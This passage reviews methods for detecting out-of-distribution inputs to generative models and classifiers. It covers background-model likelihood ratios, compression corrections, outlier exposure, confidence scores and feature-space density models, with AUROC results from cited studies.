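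A broad collection will often include some data like the builder's own, which sounds as if it would spoil the comparison. With perfect densities it does not. If a share $\pi$ of the background data comes from the training source $p^*$ and the rest from $q$, the ratio is

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{(1-\pi)\,q(x)+\pi\,p^*(x)}$$

This ratio increases with $p^*/q$, so the ranking stays the same. But it can't exceed $1/\pi$, so a large $\pi$ brings the scores closer together and makes model errors more damaging.

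A background model from the builder's own field can work better than a general one. On brain scans, with one type of magnetic resonance image as training data and three others as outliers, the raw likelihood scored 0.533. Subtracting the Tiny Images model gave 0.683, and subtracting a model of all four scan types gave 0.783. That last model was also trained on the outlier types, so its score shows what a builder can gain from knowing the outliers. A scan type missing from all the training data might be harder to detect.

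### A model of neighbouring pixels

If local features cause the problem, a builder can train a model that learns only those features, without collecting more data. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* does this with a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Its samples have plausible textures but depict nothing recognisable. The paper treats the full model as a product of local and non-local parts, $p_{\text{full}}(x) \propto p_{\text{local}}(x)\,p_{\text{non-local}}(x)$, so dividing the full model's likelihood by the local model's leaves a score for the non-local part.

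The full PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 uses 3.12 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images, and the local one uses 3.25. Both use 2.13 for SVHN, and they use 3.33 and 3.35 for CelebA. Based on these rounded averages, using the wider image therefore saves about 400 bits on an average CIFAR-10 image, about 60 on a CelebA image and almost none on an SVHN image. The AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.969 on SVHN, from 0.602 to 0.949 on CelebA, and from 0.074 to 1.000 on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

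The CelebA result stands out because SITN, the best method in the 2026 comparison by Bomatter and colleagues, reached only 0.671 on that pair. That comparison did not include the local model, and the two experiments used different generative models and may have prepared the portraits differently. The local model's CelebA result would be a good candidate for an independent test.

The size of the window determines what the ratio can detect. As the window grows, the local model approaches the full one and the ratio approaches a constant. The ratio can also miss a fault that fits inside the window. If a fine scratch on a metal part lowers the likelihood equally under both models, its effect cancels, so a local background model is unsuitable for a factory looking for scratches.

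### Compressors

A compressor such as PNG is a background model that needs no training at all. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that the complexity of an input has too much influence on its likelihood. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of their tests, in which they smoothed random noise step by step to see how simpler images affect the likelihood. Their correction subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the model's code length:

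$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high $S$ suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. Since a compressed file of $n$ bits corresponds to a probability of about $2^{-n}$, the score is again a likelihood ratio. Simple images compress well, so the formula subtracts less from their score.

In the local-model paper, FLIF, a more efficient compressor than PNG, averages 4.19 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, 2.93 on SVHN and 4.44 on CelebA. Subtracting these from the full PixelCNN's code lengths gives average scores of −1.07, −0.80 and −1.11, respectively. With this correction, SVHN's house numbers score as more suspicious than the CIFAR-10 training source, as they should, but CelebA's portraits score as slightly less suspicious. Serrà and colleagues' AUROCs for PixelCNN and FLIF follow the same pattern, at 0.929 for SVHN and 0.535 for CelebA.

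Schirrmeister and colleagues criticise that evaluation for using training images as the in-distribution examples. This tends to overstate a detector's performance because models fit training images slightly better than new ones. They also note that neither Serrà and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested cases where the raw likelihood already works. Bomatter and colleagues tested such cases in 2026 with flow matching models and PNG.

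| Training data | Out-distribution | Raw likelihood | With PNG correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction helped with models trained on CIFAR-10 and hurt with all the others. These numbers are close to those from Schirrmeister and colleagues' test of Glow and PNG, which gave 0.754 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.744 for the reverse. Since two research groups using different model families found the same gains and losses, a bad training run is unlikely to be the cause.

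The two CelebA failures arise because $S$ measures how much the trained model saves compared with PNG. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the portrait model usually saved more on unfamiliar images than on portraits. PNG uses simple prediction rules, so the saving depends partly on how badly those rules handle an image, which need not be related to whether the image is familiar.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also affects diffusion models, strongly influencing the parts of their likelihood bound that come from low noise levels. It proposes a complexity-corrected ratio that performed about as well as the best detectors of the time, but a builder should still test the correction with training sets other than CIFAR-10.

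### Refitting the model to each input

A builder can also create a separate comparison model for every input. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, designed this method for variational autoencoders after finding that many other corrections fail with them. The detector takes the trained model, continues training it on the single test input to obtain $\theta_x$, and measures the improvement:

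$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \log p(x;\theta_x) - \log p(x;\theta)$$

A large improvement suggests that training had not prepared the model well for the input. The method therefore compares the likelihood with the best likelihood achievable for that input, which is already high when the image is simple.

Regret does not always change the ranking. For a standard Gaussian whose mean is the only adjustable parameter, refitting moves the mean to $x$ and the regret is $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$. This orders inputs exactly as the density does, because every input has the same likelihood after refitting. A very flexible model can fit almost anything with enough refitting steps, so the builder should choose the number of steps before testing and use the same number for held-out familiar inputs and outliers.

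Xiao and colleagues report that their method performed best overall among those they tried on variational autoencoders, but it requires extra optimisation for every input. Bomatter and colleagues cite this as a drawback, and it would be awkward for a fast production line.

### Fine-tuned language models

Many developers of language systems already have a suitable pair of models, because they fine-tune a base model, trained on a wide range of text, on their own documents. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the base model as the background and flags a text when $p_{\text{base}}(x)/p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$ is high. The two models share an architecture, as Schirrmeister and colleagues recommend for images, and neither needs further training.

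They fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and tested on three other kinds of text: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs for testing logical inference (RTE) and full film reviews (IMDB). With Llama 2 7B, the likelihood alone had AUROCs of 0.008, 0.063 and 0.755, while the ratio scored 1.000 on all three. With Mistral 7B, the ratio scored at least 0.995.

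The low starting values exaggerate the improvement. The log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its words, so short texts tend to score higher regardless of content. Single sentences are much shorter than most newsgroup posts. Judging by the paper's notation, the likelihood baseline also comes from the base model, which was not fine-tuned on the newsgroups. The fine-tuned model's likelihood per word would be a more informative baseline.

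Other methods also detect these outliers easily. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measures distances between a pretrained model's internal representations of texts, without fine-tuning. This method scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the same three tests, so the ratio is about as good as a strong alternative on texts from a different domain. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study with smaller language models found the ratio inferior to another method, and they argue that the ratio improves as the models get larger.

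Short questions are harder to classify because a few words may not contain enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer the question first, then compute the ratio for the question and answer together. In their example, someone asked a mathematics model whether the United States has nuclear power plants, and it calculated 60% of 50 states and answered 30. Such an answer makes the mismatch much easier to detect, and including the answer consistently improved the results for certain short questions. However, the system has to generate an answer before it can reject the question, so this method can withhold answers but doesn't save the computation needed to produce them.

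### Choosing a background model

A good background model describes what the detector should ignore as well as the main model does, but is worse than the main model at describing what the detector should notice. Suppose the factory camera's detector should flag unfamiliar parts but ignore changes of lamp. The builder could train the background model on photographs of many kinds of parts under many lamps, using the same architecture, image size and processing as the main model. The main model may also need to train on some photographs taken under those lamps, because an effect cancels in the ratio only if both models handle it equally well.

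If a broad collection of data exists, it is the best starting point, and the easiest version of this approach is to use a base model that the builder has already fine-tuned. If there is no such collection but the important differences cover much of the image, a local model is more promising. Random alterations suit sequences in which long patterns matter but overall proportions don't, and they are preferably combined with a weight penalty and tuned on some real outliers. A compressor is very easy to try, but its record is too uneven for it to be the only detector.

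Two checks can reveal a background model that removes the wrong features. One is the average gap between the two models' log-likelihoods on held-out familiar inputs. If the gap is close to zero, the background model has learned nearly everything the main model has, and little remains to detect. The other is a plot of the score against the features it was supposed to ignore, such as GC-content, file size or text length. If a strong trend remains among familiar inputs, the correction was too weak, and if the trend has reversed, it was too strong.

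The PNG results show that tests on outliers should include cases where the raw likelihood works. The tests should also include each kind of fault the detector must catch, because a background model can improve the average result while causing the detector to miss one kind. If the AUROC changes sharply with the alteration rate or between training runs, a good result on one set of outliers is weak evidence that the detector will work on another.

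A ratio can also fail on inputs that resemble neither model's data. Suppose the training data follow a standard normal distribution and the background follows a normal distribution with the same variance, centred at 3. The log-ratio is then $4.5 - 3x$. An input at $x=-10$ scores 34.5, compared with 4.5 at the centre of the training data, so the detector would accept it, although a threshold on the raw likelihood would reject it. It therefore makes sense to flag very low likelihoods as well as low ratios, and to set both thresholds together on held-out inputs so that the combined false-alarm rate stays acceptable.

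## Auxiliary outliers and classifiers

A background model substitutes for missing examples of outliers. A builder who has some examples, even imperfect ones, can train a binary classifier to tell them from normal inputs, or train the generative model to give them low likelihoods, which is a form of outlier exposure. If the system already has a classifier for its real task, such as naming the type of a metal part, the builder can also flag inputs when that classifier's confidence is low. These methods fail for different reasons, although people loosely call them all classifier-based detectors.

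### Normal inputs against outliers

Suppose a binary classifier trains on equal numbers of normal inputs, with density $p^*$, and auxiliary outliers, with density $q$. Let $s(x)$ be its estimate of the probability that $x$ is normal. Standard training minimises the average of $-\log s(x)$ over normal inputs and $-\log(1-s(x))$ over outliers. Each point $x$ contributes

$$-\tfrac12\left[p^*(x)\log s(x) + q(x)\log(1-s(x))\right]$$

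Setting the derivative with respect to $s(x)$ to zero gives $s(x) = p^*(x)/(p^*(x)+q(x))$, and therefore

$$\log\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} = \log\frac{p^*(x)}{q(x)}$$

The left side is the classifier's log-odds. An ideal classifier therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the best possible score for outliers from $q$, without the builder having to model either density. Training on twice as many normal inputs as outliers would add $\log 2$ to the log-odds everywhere and leave the ranking unchanged. The threshold should still depend on how harmful each kind of error is and on the share of outliers expected in use.

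*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) uses this result to compare methods that look unrelated. For example, the true density ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier trained to separate the data from uniform noise would, so thresholding the density amounts to assuming that outliers look like such noise.

The derivation doesn't determine the classifier's output where both densities are zero, because such inputs contribute nothing to the loss. Suppose normal measurements lie between 0 and 1 and outliers between 2 and 3. Log-odds of $10(1.5-x)$ and $10(1-|x-0.5|)$ both classify the training data almost perfectly. At $x=-10$, the first gives 115, making the input near-certain to be normal, and the second gives −95, making it near-certain to be an outlier. Which one the classifier learns depends on the architecture and the details of training.

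Choi and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional example with generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data. They trained four discriminators independently, and each learned a different boundary, none of which enclosed the real data. They consider the need to specify outliers in advance a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as medical seizures are, or when an adversary produces them.

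Outliers that covered the whole input space would in principle solve the problem, but no finite collection covers the space of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, and set the threshold to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images. The classifier missed almost none of the new OpenImages photographs, 6% of SVHN's house numbers, and 84% of CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 shows different categories from CIFAR-10 in the same style, and the classifier had evidently learned little that separates the two datasets.

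### Outlier exposure for a generative model

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start with a trained model and continue training it on both normal inputs and auxiliary outliers. One of their models was a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, which had the familiar problem with house numbers. For a normal image $x_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$, the loss is

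$$\max\{0,\; n + \mathrm{NLL}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{NLL}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and $n$ is the number of pixels, 1,024 for a 32-by-32 image. If the normal image has an NLL of 7,000 and the outlier 6,000 (invented figures), the loss is 2,024. It reaches zero once the outlier's NLL is 1,024 higher than the normal image's, and from then on the pair no longer affects training. The margin stops the model from spending all its effort on outliers that it already rates as very unlikely.

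Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. They kept the test sources out of training and chose settings using separate artificial outliers, such as photographs with shuffled patches or inverted colours. Two passes of fine-tuning were enough. The table shows AUROCs and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers.

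| Test source | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 | 86.1% | 50.3% |
| Static with only extreme values | 0.442 | 0.565 | 61.4% | 50.3% |
| Average of eight sources | 0.658 | 0.837 | 66.6% | 46.4% |

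The AUROC rose for every source except Gaussian static, where it was already perfect. For house numbers it rose from below 0.5, where the ranking is mostly backwards, to 0.758. That is still too low for many uses, since catching 95% of the house numbers would mean flagging 87% of the CIFAR-10 images. In a test by Schirrmeister and colleagues, a background PixelCNN++ trained on the same Tiny Images collection scored 0.944 on this pair. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a builder with a broad set of outliers has good reason to try it as background data too.

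Outlier exposure worked better on a language model that predicts whole words. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with Wikipedia text as the outliers, and tested it on five kinds of web text. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 0.812 to 0.992. A model that predicts single characters improved less, from 0.775 to 0.863.

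After fine-tuning with outlier exposure, a generative model's likelihood no longer estimates only the density of the training data, so a builder who also needs good samples or accurate likelihoods should keep the original model.

### How far the benefit extends

Most evidence on how to choose outliers comes from task classifiers. Outlier exposure trains these classifiers to give every category equal probability when the input is an outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on noisy copies of normal images did not help detect new kinds of outlier, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from 10 categories of CIFAR-100 scored 78.5% on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of detection that takes account of how rare outliers are. The score rose to 85.1%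 with 30 categories and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images as outliers made almost no difference.

The outliers did not have to resemble the test cases. Training a house-number classifier with photographs of natural scenes as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. The benefit was much smaller when the test cases resembled the normal data. The AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757 for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, and from 0.615 to 0.631 for a scene classifier tested on scene categories it had not seen.

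*RODEO* (2025) shows a similar limit in other fields by comparing sources of outliers for several kinds of normal data. With ImageNet photographs as the outliers, the detection score was 87.3 out of 100 for CIFAR-10, but only 61.8 for head CT scans and 62.7 for Covid-19 images. Outliers adapted to each dataset raised the two medical scores to 87.3 and 79.6. On MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial inspection photographs, both scores were low, and adapted outliers did slightly worse than ImageNet photographs (61.5 against 64.6).

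If normal inputs and outliers come from different datasets, a detector can learn to tell the datasets apart by differences in camera, cropping or compression. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that such detectors tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets, so their performance on unknown inputs is hard to guarantee. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed a related problem with text, and detection improved significantly when they made the outliers look more like the normal data.

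*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test without this shortcut, in which 100 ImageNet categories were normal and 800 others were the auxiliary outliers. On average over several other test datasets, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.858 but a false-positive rate of 69% at a true-positive rate of 95%. The paper's own method lowered that false-positive rate to 64% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.808, so which method is better depends on where the builder sets the threshold.

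Builders have little guidance on choosing outliers in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods for spotting unfamiliar objects on the road, notes that methods use different outlier datasets and that there is little research on how the choice affects detection.

### Confidence scores from a task classifier

A task classifier computes a number $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each of its $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

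$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The simplest detector flags inputs whose highest probability, the maximum softmax probability, is low. A common alternative is the energy score,

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is an adjustable temperature and high energy suggests an outlier. Energy keeps information that softmax discards. With two classes, logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a maximum probability of 0.881. At $T=1$, their energies are −2.1 and −12.1, so the first input is more suspicious.

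Both scores are computed from the logits, so neither can respond to anything that the classifier ignores. Choi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that solves its task perfectly by reading only the first pixel of each image. Replacing all the other pixels with static would not change the logits, the maximum probability or the energy. Distances between the classifier's internal features would not change either, because those features contain only the first pixel. A density model of the whole image takes the other pixels into account, but it may still not rate the altered image as unlikely.

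### Uncertainty about labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mismatch is a general flaw in detectors built on classifiers trained only on normal data. Softmax and energy scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's internal features lie far from those of the training data. Both properties can be absent from an unfamiliar input or present in a familiar one.

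In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average and adjusts for how the features vary together, then detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely.

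Larger networks have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues took several networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on each network's features for both normal images and outliers, to test how well the features could separate the two when the outliers were known. Even for the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was below 95% on ImageNet-OOD, which consists of images from categories outside the training set. They call the shortfall from 100% irreducible error, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features.

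Ordinary feature-based detectors performed well below this ceiling. Using the outliers to select the most informative directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of outliers made other sets harder to detect, so a builder cannot choose the directions without knowing the outliers. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap for detectors that measure how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with labelled outliers separated them from normal data with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched it.

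Detectors that treat label uncertainty as a sign of an outlier reject some normal images and accept some outliers. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that could each supply the label, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. Confidence scores separated these normal photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their categories. Across 14 networks and three sources of outliers, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of outliers on average.

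*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that classifiers trained with some incorrect labels usually had low confidence when they misclassified normal inputs, and that the energies of those inputs overlapped with those of real outliers. A detector that relies on energy would flag many of these inputs as unfamiliar.

### Li and colleagues on the proposed repairs

Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs from a subset of ImageNet as the outliers. It improved detection of most new categories but not of MNIST's handwritten digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on photographs that showed the same categories but came from other collections or had noise, blur or similar corruptions. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, so it may also lower confidence on images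 that the classifier would otherwise classify correctly.

Li and colleagues also report a loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but it does not seem inevitable. The error rate of Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.16% to 5.27% after fine-tuning with outliers, and it fell to 4.26% when they used outliers from the start of training. Those figures don't cover changed images, so a builder who wants a classifier to tolerate a new lamp should measure its accuracy under that lamp before and after outlier exposure.

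Adding a class for outliers addresses the problem more directly. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the outlier class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the outlier class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. They conclude that this method works only if the training outliers resemble the outliers met in deployment, a condition they consider unrealistic for applications such as autonomous driving.

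They do not regard generative models as the solution either, because the density of normal data does not determine the ratio that a detector needs. In their example, normal data follow a Gaussian distribution centred at 0, outliers follow one centred at 2, and both have a variance of 1. The true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred at −10 gives 0.921, the best possible, although its average log-likelihood on normal data is 50 nats lower (calculated from the example). This model happens to rate larger values as less likely, and the outliers tend to be larger than the normal data. If the outliers were centred at −2, the same model would usually rate them as more likely than normal data.

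A model can also accurately learn distinctions that do not matter for detecting outliers. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, in which dogs and cats are equally common overall. If the model learns how common each breed is, any particular dog looks about 100 times less likely than any particular cat. That difference is irrelevant to detecting other animals. In one test, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting textures but reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

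### The reply from benchmarks

The best reply is that outlier training changes what a classifier's confidence measures. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the ideal confidence after outlier exposure:

$$\max_c p(c \mid x) = s(x)\max_c p^*(c \mid x) + \frac{1-s(x)}{K}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the ideal binary classifier's probability that $x$ is normal, and $p^*(c\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $c$ given that $x$ is normal. The multi-class classifier's confidence therefore depends on both the density ratio and label uncertainty, even though it has no class for outliers.

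The formula also shows where Li and colleagues' objection still holds. With two classes, an obvious outlier with $s(x)=0$ and a normal photograph with $s(x)=1$ that could equally well be labelled cat or dog both have a confidence of 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend giving the network a separate output for $s(x)$ and multiplying it by the highest class probability. The ambiguous photograph then scores 0.5 and the outlier 0.

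Outlier exposure and the product score performed about equally well on the benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and a 5% false-alarm rate, an ordinary classifier missed 53% of outliers, averaged over seven test sources. Outlier exposure with OpenImages photographs missed 15%, and the product missed 16%. Most of the gain came from sources unlike CIFAR-10. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, which is more similar, outlier exposure still missed 54%, compared with 60% for the ordinary classifier.

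*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports the most striking results in favour of outlier training. Its classifier identified diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The auxiliary outliers were only 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel its images. None of the three test sources appeared in training. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
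|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, no outlier training | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy, with outlier training | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The first two rows support Li and colleagues, since the classifier without outlier training was often more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. The last row goes against their view that the extra class needs training outliers close to the test cases. Outlier exposure and the extra class did not reduce accuracy on the leaves, and energy training reduced it only from 93.4% to 92.3%.

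The task was easier than it may sound, though, because apple leaves are a narrow category and nearly any photograph of something else differs from them in many ways. The detector could also have learned to recognise how the leaf photographs were taken. Shah started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cars, so the network had already been trained on some of the kinds of objects in the test. A harder test would use an unfamiliar disease on apple leaves, photographed in the same orchards. The results show that a small set of outliers can be very effective against inputs unrelated to the task, but the hamster and mouse results show that outliers can be less effective against inputs that resemble normal data.

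### Collecting outliers and keeping them out of the test

Auxiliary outliers are most worth collecting when the builder can name the likely outliers and obtain varied examples. For the factory camera, the builder could photograph parts from other product lines, tools, packaging and empty trays. A few hundred photographs of each would probably be more useful than many thousands showing the same scratch. They should be taken with the same camera, lamp and processing as the normal photographs, so that the detector cannot tell the two groups apart by recognising the setup. Photographs of normal parts under a new lamp belong with the normal data if the task classifier should handle them.

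If there are no such examples, a broad public collection is easy to try and should help with inputs that are plainly unrelated to the task, but it gives little reason to trust the detector with subtle faults. Another option is to train on unlabelled inputs from the working system, which mix normal inputs and outliers. On the apple leaves, one such method scored between 0.762 and 0.874, better than softmax but below outlier exposure on all three sources.

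The test has to measure whether the detector handles kinds of outlier that it has not trained on. A random split of the photographs would put the same tool in both training and test, and the result would be too good. The builder can avoid this in four steps:

1. Group the outliers by kind and by recording session before training anything.
2. Assign whole groups to training, tuning or the final test, and remove near-copies that appear in more than one of them.
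3. Check what the pretrained network has already seen. Li and colleagues found that AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those test images come.
4. Report results separately for new examples of the training kinds and for kinds absent from training. A large gap between them means that the detector mainly recognises outliers it already knows.

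Test outliers can also leak into the normal training data, which makes a good detector look bad. In a benchmark of scanned documents, memos served as the outliers even though both the network and the detector had trained on them as normal. The detector's score rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained.

Balachandran suggests a check that needs no retraining of the network. If a simple classifier with access to the labels separates the supposed outliers from normal inputs almost perfectly, but every detector fitted to normal data scores below 0.65, the outliers may have been part of the normal data. The check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It does not detect auxiliary outliers that reappear in the test, because those raise the score. To find them, the builder has to compare the files and their sources directly.

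After the final test, the builder may want to add the test outliers to the training set. This will probably improve the detector, but the old test result won't apply to the new version, which must be tested on another kind of outlier.

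## Changing the data representation or the model

A builder can also keep the likelihood as the score but model a different representation of the data. If raw pixels are the problem, likelihoods should work better on features that reflect what an image shows, such as the internal activations of a trained classifier, whereas a flaw in likelihood itself should persist on any representation. The evidence mostly suggests that the pixels are the problem, although simpler scores on the same features often detect outliers at least as well as a generative model does.

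### What a flow learns from pixels

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson examined the layers of Real NVP and Glow. Each layer copies some of the values, written $a$, and uses them to replace every remaining value $b_i$ with

$$b_i' = e^{s_i(a)}\,\bigl(b_i + t_i(a)\bigr)$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$. The layer's volume term is the sum of the values of $s$, so training pushes them up. But a large scale also moves the code away from the centre of the Gaussian, unless the shift has first brought the values close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when $-t$ accurately predicts the pixels that the layer transforms. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the error by 10 and still output 1, and this scaling adds 2.3 nats to the log-likelihood. If the prediction is off by only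 0.01, the layer can multiply the error by 100, which adds 4.6 nats.

Flows often alternate copied and transformed pixels like the squares of a checkerboard, so they can predict each transformed pixel from its known neighbours, which usually have a similar colour. A flow trained on clothing can do this equally well on handwritten digits. The method works best on large patches of one colour, which helps explain why simple images receive such high likelihoods.

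Removing access to neighbouring pixels did not solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothing, with each layer predicting one half of the image from the other. Given digits, the first layer predicted poorly, but the next two reproduced halves of the digits almost perfectly. The flow could not have learned to complete digits from clothing, so the later layers must have had another source of information. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

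Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the flow's architecture can clearly separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when the flow is trained to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. But the flow they trained this way gave CelebA's portraits likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's. Ordinary training doesn't favor even this partial solution. They prove that for any bounded density, there is another that agrees with it on every training image and is as high as one likes on any finite set of outliers. Which of these densities a flow learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

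### A flow on pretrained features

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced each image with 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained Real NVP on these features. The table compares AUROCs.

| Training data | Out-distribution | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
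| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The features improved every result and did not harm the pairs that already worked. They have more than half as many values as the images, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. The flow also changed, using fully connected internal networks instead of convolutional ones, but the size of the improvement makes the features the more likely cause.

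CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, still has by far the lowest score. The experiment also doesn't show that a flow is the right model for these features, because it includes no comparison with a simpler detector on them.

### A diffusion model on classifier features

Järve and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. They used ResNet-18 classifiers from OpenOOD, a public suite of detection benchmarks, and took 512 features from the layer before the output. On these features they trained a variational diffusion model, which learns its own schedule for adding noise. They tried three scores:

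- The likelihood of the features, which they computed by following the deterministic version of the denoising process.
- The likelihood of only the noise at the end of that path, under a Gaussian.
- A class-based score. The diffusion model predicts the noise in heavily noised features five times, each time assuming one of the classifier's five most probable classes. The score is high if one class gives a much smaller error than the others.

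For comparison, they chose six methods that ranked among the best in OpenOOD and used the same classifiers and no outliers. One of these measures the distance from an input's features to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Near outliers resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, while far outliers include digits and textures. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Training data | Outliers | Feature likelihood | Noise likelihood | Class-based score | Nearest neighbours | Best of the six |
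|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.809 | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.932 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, likelihood detects out-of-distribution data fairly well when it is computed on features instead of pixels. Feature likelihoods separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.933, whereas pixel likelihoods are higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. Järve and colleagues conclude that feature space is suitable for density-based detection, and say they aimed to show that such methods are competitive, not that they are superior.

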